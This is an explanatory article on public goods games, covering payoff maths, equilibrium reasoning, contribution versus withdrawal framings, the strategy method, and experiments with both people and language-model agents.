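# Public goods games as a measure of cooperation and free-riding among AI agents

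## How the public goods game works

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of a private endowment to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Economists have used the game for decades to study when people cooperate. Researchers now also run it with AI agents, mostly language models (the systems behind chatbots), because organisations have started using several such agents alongside one another.

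In economics, a public good is something that everyone in a group can use whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A lamp over a shared lane is an example. It lights the way for households that did not pay as well as for those that did, so each household does best if its neighbours buy the lamp. If every household reasons this way, nobody buys the lamp, even though each would rather pay a share than have no light. This is the free-rider problem. In the game, free-riding means taking an equal share of the pool's return while contributing little or nothing.

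AI agents that share a budget can face much the same problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a case in which an organisation gives a team of agents one pool of credits for an online service and refills it daily. Each agent calls the service whenever that helps its own task, and none has an incentive to hold back. The credits run out well before the refill and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used the service sparingly. Unlike the light from a lamp, credits that one agent uses are gone for the others. An agent can contribute here by using fewer credits, and experimenters can also run the game in this form, with a pool that starts full.

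Agents can fail to share a resource without any of them free-riding, though. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe starting 11 coding agents at once on a single account with an AI provider. Three crashed on connection and server errors, although the account had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn. They estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented every crash. No agent stood to gain from the crowding, so this was a failure of coordination rather than free-riding, but a count of unfinished tasks would not distinguish the two. The public goods game is useful because the experimenter sets exactly how each choice affects the player's own payoff and everyone else's.

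### The payoff and the condition for a dilemma

In the standard, linear form of the game, a player's payoff for one round is

> payoff = (e − c) + m × C / N

where e is the player's endowment, c is the player's own contribution, C is the sum of all contributions (the player's own included), m is the multiplier and N is the size of the group. The bracket holds the tokens the player kept. The rest is the player's share of the pool.

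When a player moves one more token from the private account to the pool, that player loses the token and gets m/N of a token back. Economists call m/N, the amount each member receives from one contributed token, the marginal per-capita return. The player's own payoff therefore changes by m/N − 1, which is a loss whenever m is smaller than N. Because all N members receive m/N, the group gets m tokens for the one contributed, a change of m − 1, which is a gain whenever m is larger than 1.

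The interests of the player and the group conflict only when the multiplier is between 1 and the group size, N. Below 1, contributing reduces the total number of tokens, so nobody has a reason to do it. Above N, a player gets back more than one token for each token contributed, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. At exactly 1, contributing only moves tokens from the giver to the others, and at exactly N, the giver gets back what they gave.

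Within these limits, the temptation to free-ride can be large or almost nil. The experiments in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) put three language models in a group and used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. At 1.1, a player who contributes one token loses about 0.63 tokens and the other two gain about 0.73 between them, so the group barely profits. At 2.9, the contributor loses about 0.03 and the others gain about 1.93. A purely self-interested player contributes nothing in either case, but one who cares even slightly about the others would contribute at 2.9 and might well refuse at 1.1. A contribution rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much players lose by contributing.

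### Four players, 20 tokens, a multiplier of 1.6

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a version of the game in which four players receive 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. The marginal per-capita return is 1.6/4, or 0.4.

If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pool holds 60 tokens, grows to 96 and pays each player 24. The three contributors end with 24 tokens each, while the free-rider ends with 44 because it also kept its original 20.

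For each token contributed, a player gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The other three players receive 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of experiments with people by the economist John Ledyard, opens with an example that has the same structure. Four students have $5 each and put some of it into envelopes, and the experimenter doubles the total. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the giver and $1.50 in total to the other three.

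The table shows a player's payoff for contributing everything and for contributing nothing, depending on how many of the other three players contribute their full 20. The rest of those three contribute nothing.

| Others who contribute 20 | Payoff for contributing 20 | Payoff for contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Contributing nothing pays 12 tokens more in every row. An action is dominated when another action pays the player more whatever the others do, and in this game contributing nothing dominates every contribution above zero. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for cooperation among language models, call the elimination of dominated actions the least controversial of the standard accounts of rational play. Its appeal is that players reach the same answer whether they expect the other three to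 be generous or selfish.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is an equilibrium for all four players to contribute zero, because a player who alone switched to contributing 20 would drop from 20 tokens to 8. If all four contribute 20, any one of them could go from 32 tokens to 44 by switching to zero, so this is not an equilibrium. Contributing zero earns a player the most whatever the others do, so a single round has no other equilibrium.

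Group welfare, the sum of all payoffs, ranks the outcomes the other way. It is 128 tokens when everyone contributes, 116 with one free-rider and 80 when nobody contributes. Experimenters often report the sum as a percentage of the highest possible sum, a practice Ledyard describes, but on that measure a group that does not cooperate at all still scores 62.5%. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that universal free-riding counts as 0 and full cooperation as 1. On that scale the group with one free-rider scores 0.75, which is also the fraction of its tokens that it contributed. The two numbers always agree in the plain linear game, but they differ once players pay to punish one another, because punishment uses up tokens.

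The incentive to free-ride depends on group size as well as the multiplier. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the endowment of 20 and the multiplier of 1.6 but used seven players. When all seven share one pool, full contribution still pays each player 32 tokens. But the marginal per-capita return falls to about 0.23, so a player loses about 0.77 of each token contributed, and a lone free-rider ends up with about 47 tokens while each contributor gets about 27. Madmoun and Lahlou ran some of their four-player games with a multiplier of 4.0, the upper limit. Groups that could exchange messages contributed everything at that multiplier, but because players lose nothing by contributing, this is weak evidence of willingness to sacrifice.

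In a single round of the 1.6 game, a player who contributes 20 tokens ends up with 12 fewer than if they had contributed nothing, whatever the others do. That player either wanted something besides their own tokens or did not understand the payoffs. A contribution of zero is hard to interpret because both self-interest and conditional cooperation can explain it. Conditional cooperation is the habit of contributing more when others contribute more or are expected to. A conditional cooperator who expects the others to contribute nothing will therefore contribute nothing, as a selfish player would.

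### Why the last round matters

Most experiments repeat the game, giving players a new endowment each round and showing them what happened in earlier rounds. By contributing, a player can then keep the others contributing and recover the initial loss in later rounds. Whether a self-interested player can count on this depends a good deal on whether the players know when the game will end.

Suppose the players know that there are ten rounds. In round ten there is no later round to influence, so only the payoffs in the table matter and each self-interested player contributes nothing. All of them can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, and contributing in round nine is also a loss. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Four players who follow it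 earn 200 tokens each over the ten rounds, when full contribution would have earned them 320 each. Ambrus and Pathak describe zero contributions as the standard prediction for a game with a fixed end, but they point out that considerable evidence from experiments with people contradicts it.

The backward induction argument requires all four players to be selfish, and each to be confident that the others are selfish and will follow the argument through. Suppose instead that one selfish player is grouped with three who contribute 20 as long as everybody did so in the round before, and otherwise contribute nothing. If the selfish player free-rides from the start, they earn 44 in round one and 20 in each of the other nine rounds, or 224 in total. If they contribute 20 for nine rounds and free-ride only in the tenth, they earn nine times 32 plus 44, or 332. A selfish player with partners like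 these should therefore contribute in full until the last round. High contributions early in a game with a known end are thus compatible with pure self-interest, and last-round contributions are better evidence of whether a player is selfish.

If players don't know which round will be the last, they have no final round from which to start backward induction. Researchers usually create this uncertainty by deciding at random after each round whether to play another. Tewolde and colleagues do this with a continuation probability of 0.8. Self-interested players can then sustain cooperation with a trigger strategy, in which each player contributes everything until someone contributes less, and nothing from then on.

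The four-player game shows when this works. A player who stops contributing earns 44 tokens instead of 32 in that round, a gain of 12, but earns 20 instead of 32 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. With a continuation probability of d, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). Stopping therefore brings no net gain on average if d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d is at least one half. At 0.8, the players can expect four more rounds, so the gain of 12 comes with an expected loss of 48. The same calculation gives a threshold of one half for the three-player game in *CoopEval*, which has a multiplier of 1.5, so 0.8 is well above the threshold there too.

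This makes full contribution a possible outcome among selfish players, but not the only one. If nobody else will ever contribute, a player does best not to contribute either, so universal free-riding remains an equilibrium however likely the next round is. Theory alone is not enough to predict where a group will settle. Experiments with pairs of people tend to find more cooperation when the end is random, but not all do. According to the review in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Dal Bó found more cooperation with a random end than with a fixed one in the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of the public goods game, while Normann and Wallace found no significant difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed the accumulated data in 2018 and concluded that a random end generally raises cooperation, and raises it more as people gain experience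 of the game.

### How a language model plays

When language models play the game, a computer program runs it. At the start of each round, the program writes a prompt for each player. In the version by Madmoun and Lahlou, the prompt gives the model a player number and an objective, explains the rules and the payoff formula, and lists every player's contributions in earlier rounds. It ends with an instruction to reason step by step and then give a contribution as a whole number from 0 to 20, in a fixed format that a program can read. The program sends each prompt separately, extracts the number from each reply, calculates the four payoffs, and adds the round to the history for the next set of prompts.

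Between one call and the next the model keeps no memory of its own in a set-up like this. Whatever it has to go on about the past is in the prompt, and experimenters differ a good deal in what they put there:

- Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, supply the full list of every player's contributions but no running total, so a model that needs the total has to add it up.
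- Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues supply the last five rounds, together with the reasons the model itself gave at the time. They shuffle the other players' labels every round, which prevents a player from tracking one particular free-rider.
- Tewolde and colleagues supply the last three rounds. They ask for a probability for each action instead of a number of tokens, and their program then draws the action.
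- The prompts in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* include worked examples of the payoffs and announce in advance that there will be ten rounds.

The design of the game can also affect how much people give. Ledyard counted at least twelve design choices in his simple four-student experiment, including the size of the endowment, whether the players may talk and whether they see each other's contributions. For each of the twelve, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on giving. When the players are language models, many of these choices become choices of wording, which are easy to vary and easy to overlook.

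The replies also vary by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Experimenters therefore repeat each condition. Huynh and colleagues ran each one ten times, and Madmoun and Lahlou ran each one 30 times in their main experiment. The relevant sample size is the number of games, because six players who have seen the same history for ten rounds do not provide 60 independent observations. Huynh and colleagues therefore treat each game as a single unit in their statistics.

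The experimenter also has to decide who the other players are. In self-play, all the players are copies of one model, each with its own prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used self-play in their groups of seven. In a mixed group, the players are different models, or models and people. Madmoun and Lahlou grouped four models from four developers and assigned the player positions at random, while Tewolde and colleagues tried every combination of the six models they tested.

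Self-play is simple to run and gives each model its own score, but it can hide how the model decides. Suppose one model always contributes 20, and another starts at 20 and then matches the average of the other players. Among copies of themselves, both contribute 20 in every round, so self-play cannot distinguish them. If each plays with three free-riders instead, their contributions differ from the second round. Huynh and colleagues raise this objection to using self-play to test whether a model responds to its situation at all. A model that knew its partners were copies might also reason that all four will choose alike, and so compare the 32 tokens each receives if all contribute everything with the 20 each keeps if none contribute. The argument from dominated actions excludes this comparison because it holds the other players' choices fixed.

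Ledyard's students were paid real dollars for their tokens. A language model's payoff is only a number in a text, so the model needs some other reason to prefer a larger one. That reason can be an instruction in the prompt or a tendency acquired in training. Game theorists assume that the payoff covers everything the player cares about, and Tewolde and colleagues note that without this assumption their games would not be real dilemmas. They therefore instruct every model to maximise its own points. Madmoun and Lahlou likewise make the personal score the player's "sole objective", while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately state no goal.

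Instructing a model to maximise its own points tests something different from giving it no goal, even if the rules of the game are identical. With that instruction, a model that free-rides in a single-round game is doing what it was asked to do, and one that contributes has either miscalculated or not followed the instruction. Without a stated goal, contributing breaks no instruction and comes closer to showing what the model does by default. Free-riding is then the more informative result, because the model pursued its own payoff without being told to.

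Huynh and colleagues tested how much the stated goal matters. They used a collective-risk game, in which the group must reach a target or risk losing what its members kept. In one condition they set the risk to zero, so contributing could not raise anyone's payoff. Four of their five models contributed anyway. Rewriting the prompt in neutral terms did not lower these contributions. Telling the models at the start of the prompt that only their own final cash payoff mattered did lower them for most of the models, even though the rules and payoffs were unchanged.

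## What contributions and withdrawals record

Four players who meet for ten rounds make 40 decisions, which experimenters usually reduce to one or two figures. Groups that behave quite differently can have the same figure. Even when payoffs are identical, how much people cooperate depends on whether they put tokens into the pool or take them out, so the amount a player contributes or withdraws doesn't depend only on the player.

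### The usual measures

The most common measure is the mean contribution, in tokens or as a share of the endowment. It shows how much the group contributed but not how much each player did. In the game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, all four players might contribute 10, or two might contribute 20 and two nothing. The mean is 10 in both cases, and the pool of 40 tokens grows to 64 and returns 16 to each player.

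| Player | Tokens kept | Share of the pool | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the group where all give 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Contributor of 20 in the split group | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Contributor of 0 in the split group | 20 | 16 | 36 |

Compared with a round in which nobody contributes, everyone in the even group gains 6 tokens. In the split group, each contributor loses 4 and each free-rider gains 16. Group welfare is 104 tokens in both groups, so an experimenter has to report the spread of contributions or the individual payoffs to tell them apart.

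Real data can be just as uneven. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* (Johnson, 2024) reanalysed one of the experiments from *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017). In that experiment, 256 students played 27 rounds with new partners each time. Half of them took tokens out of a full pool, and a token left there counts as a contribution. The mean contribution fell from 6.5 tokens out of 20 in the first round to 1.1 in the last, and the median was zero from round three onwards. In the last round, 21% of the students still contributed an average of about 5 tokens each, while the rest contributed nothing.

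The first-round contribution is useful because players make it before seeing what others do. It still reflects their expectations as well as their attitude and, in a repeated game, their plans. In an experiment by Gächter and colleagues, first-round contributions came to 29.5 out of 80 tokens when the groups were reshuffled every round and 41.3 when they stayed together. The payoffs were the same, so some of the students in fixed groups were probably giving to encourage their partners. First-round contributions also don't reliably predict later ones. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60% whether the prompts were in English or Vietnamese, then fell faster in Vietnamese.

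Experimenters have to choose whether to report the change in contributions over rounds in percentage points or as a proportion of the initial level. Andreoni (1994), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, described the same game to two sets of students in two ways. Over ten rounds, the mean contribution fell from 47.5% of the endowment to 20.9% in one set and from 27.8% to 1.0% in the other. Both fell by about 27 percentage points, but this was 56% of the initial level in the first set and 96% in the second. A decline also has no single cause. Conditional cooperators may be matching partners who contributed less than they expected, or players may be learning that contributing costs them money.

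Last-round contributions are more informative about selfishness than earlier ones, but only if the players know that the round is the last. Gächter and colleagues did not tell their students how many rounds there would be, so the students did not know that round 27 was the last. Even with a known end, a conditional cooperator whose group has already stopped contributing will contribute nothing, just as a selfish player would.

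The share of players classed as free-riders depends on the experimenter's cut-off. If four players each contribute 1 token out of 20, none is a free-rider under a cut-off of zero, but all four are under a cut-off of 10%. Andreoni counted only players who contributed nothing. In the more cooperative of his two conditions, their share rose from 30% to 42.5% over the ten rounds. Among players who contributed something, the average contribution fell from about 68% of the endowment to about 36%, so most of the decline in total contributions came from people giving less, which a count of zeros doesn't measure.

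A group that punishes its members can contribute a lot and still end up poorer than one that contributes little and punishes nobody. In a further experiment by Gächter and colleagues, each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit of money and the target 3, so the group lost 4. Each contributed token raised group welfare by 0.6 units, so one punishment point canceled the gain from almost seven tokens.

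### The strategy method

None of these measures can tell a free-rider from a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others. The strategy method can, because it asks each player for a complete plan. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr published an influential version in 2001, and Gächter and colleagues used a variant of it:

1. Each of the four players chooses an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others will do.
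2. Each player then fills in a table with 21 rows. Every row gives a possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20, and the player writes down what they would contribute in that case.
3. A random draw picks one player. For the other three, the ordinary contributions count. The computer takes their average, rounds it, and reads the fourth player's contribution from the matching row.

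If the three ordinary contributions are 5, 10 and 12, their average is 9, and a fourth player who wrote 8 in row 9 contributes 8. Any row might determine how much real money players earn, so they have a reason to fill in every row carefully. Someone who wants only to maximise their own earnings should write zero in all 21 rows.

The researchers then sort the completed tables into types. A free-rider contributes zero in every row. A conditional cooperator's contributions rise with the others' average contribution, either without ever falling or with a positive rank correlation significant at the 1% level. Every remaining pattern, such as a rise followed by a fall, counts as "other".

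To predict an actual contribution, the researchers also need to know what the player expects the other three to contribute, so they ask for a guess and pay for accuracy. A player whose table matches the others' contributions exactly will contribute 15 tokens when expecting 15 and nothing when expecting nothing, even though the player's attitude has not changed. In the single-round experiment by Gächter and colleagues, predictions made this way were within 2 tokens of the actual contribution about 62% of the time.

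The tables are useful but far from perfect. In a later online study, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021), even people whose tables contained only zeros tended to contribute more in the actual game when they expected others to contribute more. The correlation was 0.68, although their tables implied no relationship. Some tables in which contributions rise with those of others may also reflect confusion about the payoffs.

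### A pool that starts full

In the withdrawal version, the players start with nothing and the pool starts with 80 tokens. Each of the four players takes between 0 and 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies whatever is left by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. If w is the player's own withdrawal and W is the sum of all withdrawals, then

> payoff = w + 0.4 × (80 − W)

This is the contribution game in another form. Let c stand for the tokens that a player could have taken but left in the pool, so that c = 20 − w. It follows that w = 20 − c and, adding up over the four players, that W = 80 − C. Substituting both into the formula gives

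> payoff = (20 − c) + 0.4 × (80 − (80 − C)) = (20 − c) + 0.4 × C

which is the payoff in the contribution version. Each withdrawal corresponds to exactly one contribution, so for any combination of choices all four players earn the same in both versions. The proof works for any group size, endowment and multiplier if the pool starts with all the players' endowments in it.

The dilemma is therefore the same in the withdrawal version, where the selfish choice is to take all 20 tokens. A player who cares about the others' earnings, or about how equal the earnings are, also faces the same set of outcomes in both versions. If people behave differently in the two, something other than the payoffs must be influencing them.

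A game's name does not reliably indicate which version it is. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 language models on six games. In their "Common-Pool Resource" game, ten players each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the remainder is tripled and shared. This is the withdrawal version of a contribution game with an endowment of 10 and a multiplier of 3. In their "O-Ring" game, however, a withdrawal is an investment in the team's work. Players pay for every unit they withdraw, and the group does best if each withdraws 6. Kumar and colleagues report that models with high O-Ring withdrawals do worse in scientific teams, but these withdrawals therefore do not measure free-riding in the sense used here.

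### What people do in the two versions

Andreoni's experiment, published in 1995, is the classic demonstration that the description of a public goods game affects how people play, although the public account never started full. He put 80 students into groups of five and gave each student 60 tokens. A token in the private account earned its owner 1 cent, and a token in the public account earned every member half a cent. Half of the students read that public investment benefits the others. The rest read that each private token reduces each other player's earnings by half a cent, and they automatically received 120 cents per round to keep the payoffs identical.

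Students who read about benefits contributed an average of 33.6% of their tokens, while those who read about harm contributed 16.2%. In an average round, 34.5% of the first set and 63.5% of the second contributed nothing. Only one student failed questions about the incentives afterwards, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. Andreoni concluded that people must enjoy doing good more than they enjoy not doing harm. The 80 students are not 80 independent observations, because each condition had only two sessions and the students were reacting to one another after the first round. But the gap was already there in the first round, when their choices were independent.

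Park (2000), in *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, repeated the comparison after measuring how much people generally value their own and others' gains. The negative description strongly affected people with an individualistic outlook but had little effect on those with a cooperative one.

Gächter and colleagues tested the actual withdrawal version with 876 students, using the payoffs worked through above. Isler and colleagues ran the comparison online with 3,653 participants in Britain. Participants played a single round in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 2. The table gives the share of the maximum that ended up in the pool.

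| Experiment | Participants | Contribution version | Withdrawal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gächter and colleagues, single round | 288 | 41% | 30% |
| Gächter and colleagues, new partners each round, round 1 | 256 | 37% | 28% |
| Gächter and colleagues, fixed groups, all 27 rounds | 160 | 21% | 13% |
| Gächter and colleagues, fixed groups with punishment | 172 | 55% | 54% |
| Isler and colleagues, single round | 3,653 | 66% | 61% |

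People cooperated less when cooperating meant leaving tokens in the pool than when it meant putting them in. This is surprising because people tend to stick with the status quo, which in the withdrawal version is full cooperation. One reason may be that fewer people match others' cooperation in that version. Using the strategy method, Gächter and colleagues classified 64% of their students as conditional cooperators in the contribution version but only 42% in the withdrawal version, while the share of free-riders rose from 17% to 28%. They suggest that people see putting tokens in as more generous than leaving them there, and so feel less need to return the favour in the withdrawal version. The gap closed when students could punish each other, partly because they punished low cooperation more heavily in the withdrawal version.

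The effect is real but too small to appear in every experiment. Gächter and colleagues used their data to simulate 1,000 experiments with 60 people per version, a typical size for the field. Cooperation was lower in the withdrawal version in 70% of them. That fits the earlier literature they cite, in which four studies found more cooperation in giving, one found more in taking and five found no significant difference. In the much larger online study, the difference without time limits was only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with Isler and colleagues' figure of 0.59 for the earlier laboratory effect.

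In the online study, the means understate how much behavior differed between the two versions of the game. In the four conditions with time limits, 1% to 5% of people in the contribution version contributed nothing, while 8% to 11% in the withdrawal version withdrew everything. But the strategy method classified only 4% of participants in the withdrawal version as free-riders. Many of those who took everything would apparently have left something if their partners had been more generous. People in the withdrawal version did expect less of others, about 5.1 tokens compared with 6.0 in the contribution version.

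Time to think may also matter. The gap between the versions was 7.2 percentage points when people had to decide within five seconds, and 1.3 when they had to wait at least ten seconds. An earlier round of the study with a ten-second limit found no such pattern, so this result needs to be replicated.

The two versions also drew participants' attention to different parts of the problem. After playing, 62% of participants in the withdrawal version correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most, compared with 44% in the contribution version. For the choice that was best for the group, the figures were 60% and 75%. When Isler and colleagues controlled for the two answers separately in their second experiment, the version of the game no longer had a significant effect. The difference may therefore lie partly in what people notice rather than in how generous they are. However, because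 participants answered the questions after playing, they may have been justifying their choices.

### Reading a contribution as a trait

Contributions do not measure a fixed amount of generosity, because equivalent games can produce different amounts. The students who contributed 41% would probably have contributed 30% from a different starting position, so the figure does not show that they were "41% cooperative". A score of this kind describes a player in a particular version of the game, and comparing scores across versions is unsafe even if the payoffs are identical.

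This does not rule out stable differences between people. Each participant in these experiments played only one version, so the average could shift between versions while people's ranking stayed the same, with the most generous contributors also taking the least. Some evidence supports stability within each version, as students with rising tables responded more strongly to their partners in later rounds than students whose tables contained only zeros.

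The question would be easier to settle for a language model, because an experimenter can run the same model in both versions as often as needed, with no memory of one carried into the other. No published study appears to have done this with equivalent games. The closest is Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, which gave seven models an extraction game and a contribution game, each with choices from 0 to 30, but with different payoffs. In the extraction game, each token taken lowers the value of all the others, so selfish players would stop at about 18. In the contribution game, players lose what they contributed unless the total reaches 60. Montero-Porras and colleagues warn that differences between the games cannot be attributed to any one feature.

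With payoffs held constant, the models became more likely to choose a number when it was already filled in. The size of this effect depended on the sentence introducing the number, and the same model could follow a suggestion under one wording and almost ignore it under another. So the choices of AI models also depend on presentation. Until someone runs both versions, we can only guess whether AI models would reverse the human pattern. They might, because a full pool resembles a default of full cooperation, and a model that follows defaults might withdraw nothing.

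### Resources that regrow, and leaving the group

Other AI studies, including *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), use a public goods game alongside a game about taking from a resource that regrows. The second game differs from the withdrawal version because what players take now affects how much there will be to take later.

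The best-known example is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a stock of up to 100 units, from which each agent privately decides how much to harvest. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 units, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds. In the original GovSim, the agents also talk between harvests.

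Starting from a stock of 100 units, a group can take 50 every round indefinitely, for a total of 600 over 12 rounds. If it tries to take 60 each round, the stock recovers to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the third harvest exhausts it, leaving the group with a total of 160. Even a small excess each round therefore depletes the stock for everyone, including the agents that took too much.

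In GovSim, an agent may leave fish in the lake for selfish reasons. Even with the whole lake to itself, it would leave half of them so that it could catch more later, whereas a selfish player in the withdrawal version always takes the maximum. In the twelfth and last round, taking all the fish does the group no harm, because any left in the lake earn nobody anything. A token left in the withdrawal pool, however, benefits every member in every round, including the last.

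A collapse can also result from poor planning. Piatti and colleagues found that none of their models kept the resource going in more than 54% of runs. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures happened because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of harvesting. GovSim has an optional hint that tells an agent what would happen if everyone harvested as much as it is about to. Those models are now well out of date, but a depleted lake still doesn't show whether the agents were greedy or bad at forecasting.

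Researchers have since used GovSim mainly to study how groups organise themselves. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives some agents more power than others, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents. *Relational Priors* keeps GovSim's five original measures: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. The inequality measure is useful because it picks up the kind of split between agents that a mean contribution hides.

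In everyday language, "withdrawal" can also mean leaving the group, which has different consequences. Suppose three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the multiplier is 1.6. If a fourth player free-rides, the three earn 24 each, as before. If the fourth player instead leaves with their 20 tokens, the remaining three share a pool of 96 and earn 32 each, the same as if all four had contributed. Compared with full contribution, only free-riding reduces the others' earnings, by 8 tokens each.

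## What people do in the game

People who play the contribution version usually start by contributing about half of their endowment and give less in later rounds. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 such games with 17,940 players. The average first contribution was 49% of the endowment, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At that rate, a group that starts at 49% would contribute about 27% in round ten and average 38% over the ten rounds. The backward-induction prediction of zero is therefore wrong at the start of the game and usually still wrong at the end.

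### The return, the group size and talk

Behavior varies a lot around these averages, partly because of the payoffs. In *Divergent Evidence on Free Riding*, Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) ran ten-round games with undergraduates in Arizona, using groups of 4 or 10 and a marginal per-capita return of 0.3 or 0.75. Ledyard reproduces their results.

| Group size | Marginal per-capita return | Multiplier | Mean contribution |
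|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 59% |

People free-ride less when they gain less by it. A higher return also reduced the decline in contributions. At a return of 0.3, contributions fell from 43% in the first round to 17% in the last, while at 0.75 they fell only from 60% to 57%.

Whether larger groups contribute more depends on what the experimenter holds constant. With the marginal per-capita return fixed at 0.3, groups of 10 contributed more than groups of 4, perhaps because each token helped nine other people instead of three. With the multiplier fixed at 3, groups of 10 contributed much less than groups of 4, because each player's own return fell from 0.75 to 0.3. Isaac and Walker later tested groups of 40 and 100 with Williams, and raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 no longer made a significant difference. Contributions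 in groups of 40 dropped to about the level of groups of 4 with a return of 0.3 only when they cut the return to 0.03. The multiplier is 1.2 in both cases, so people in large groups may be responding to what the group gains as well as to what they lose.

Talking has a large effect on cooperation, although messages don't change anyone's payoffs and a selfish player should ignore them. In a single-round experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee that Ledyard describes, relevant discussion raised cooperation from 31% to a little over 70%. When Isaac and Walker (1988) let groups talk in a repeated game with a return of 0.3, contributions averaged more than 80%. Sell and Wilson let players only announce what they intended to contribute. The mean contribution was 59% when players could also see what the others had contributed in earlier rounds, and 34% when they could not. Groups with neither announcements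 nor feedback contributed 60%, so announcements that players cannot check may reduce contributions.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies with 711 groups and confirmed that contributions rise with the marginal per-capita return and with communication. Groups also contributed more when they stayed together, when the instructions described contributing in positive terms and when the players were children. They contributed less when endowments were unequal, when players had taken part in such experiments before and when the experimenter asked them beforehand what they expected of the others.

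### Why contributions decline

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used the strategy method, in which players fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. The 44 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did, and about 30% were free-riders. Another 14% raised their contributions until the others averaged about 10 tokens, then lowered them. Later studies found broadly similar shares.

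| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| Andreozzi and colleagues, first round | 134 | 67% | 22% |

The second row comes from Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*. The third comes from Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), *The stability of conditional cooperation*, who used a related two-player game. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, reclassified more than 7,000 people from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was again the most common type, and free-riding was frequent. Very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did, so an AI agent that does this is unusual by human standards even if its average contribution looks normal.

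If four players each match what the others gave in the last round, they keep contributing what they started with, so conditional cooperation does not by itself make contributions fall. But only four of the 44 students in Zurich matched the others exactly. In the conditional cooperators' tables, only 12% of entries were higher than the others' average, and most of the entries that didn't match it were lower.

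Fischbacher and Gächter's 140 tables average out to roughly this line:

> own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

Suppose four players all follow it, and each expects the others to repeat their last contribution. Each player starts by contributing 8 tokens, the average first-round contribution in the experiment.

1. In round two, each expects 8 tokens from the others and contributes 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4.
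2. In round three, each expects 4.4 and contributes about 2.8.
3. In round four, each expects 2.8 and contributes about 2.1.
4. Contributions level off near 1.7 tokens, the amount at which the line gives back the number the players put in.

Contributions fall by almost four-fifths even though none of the four players is a free-rider. Adding free-riders would make the decline start from a lower level.

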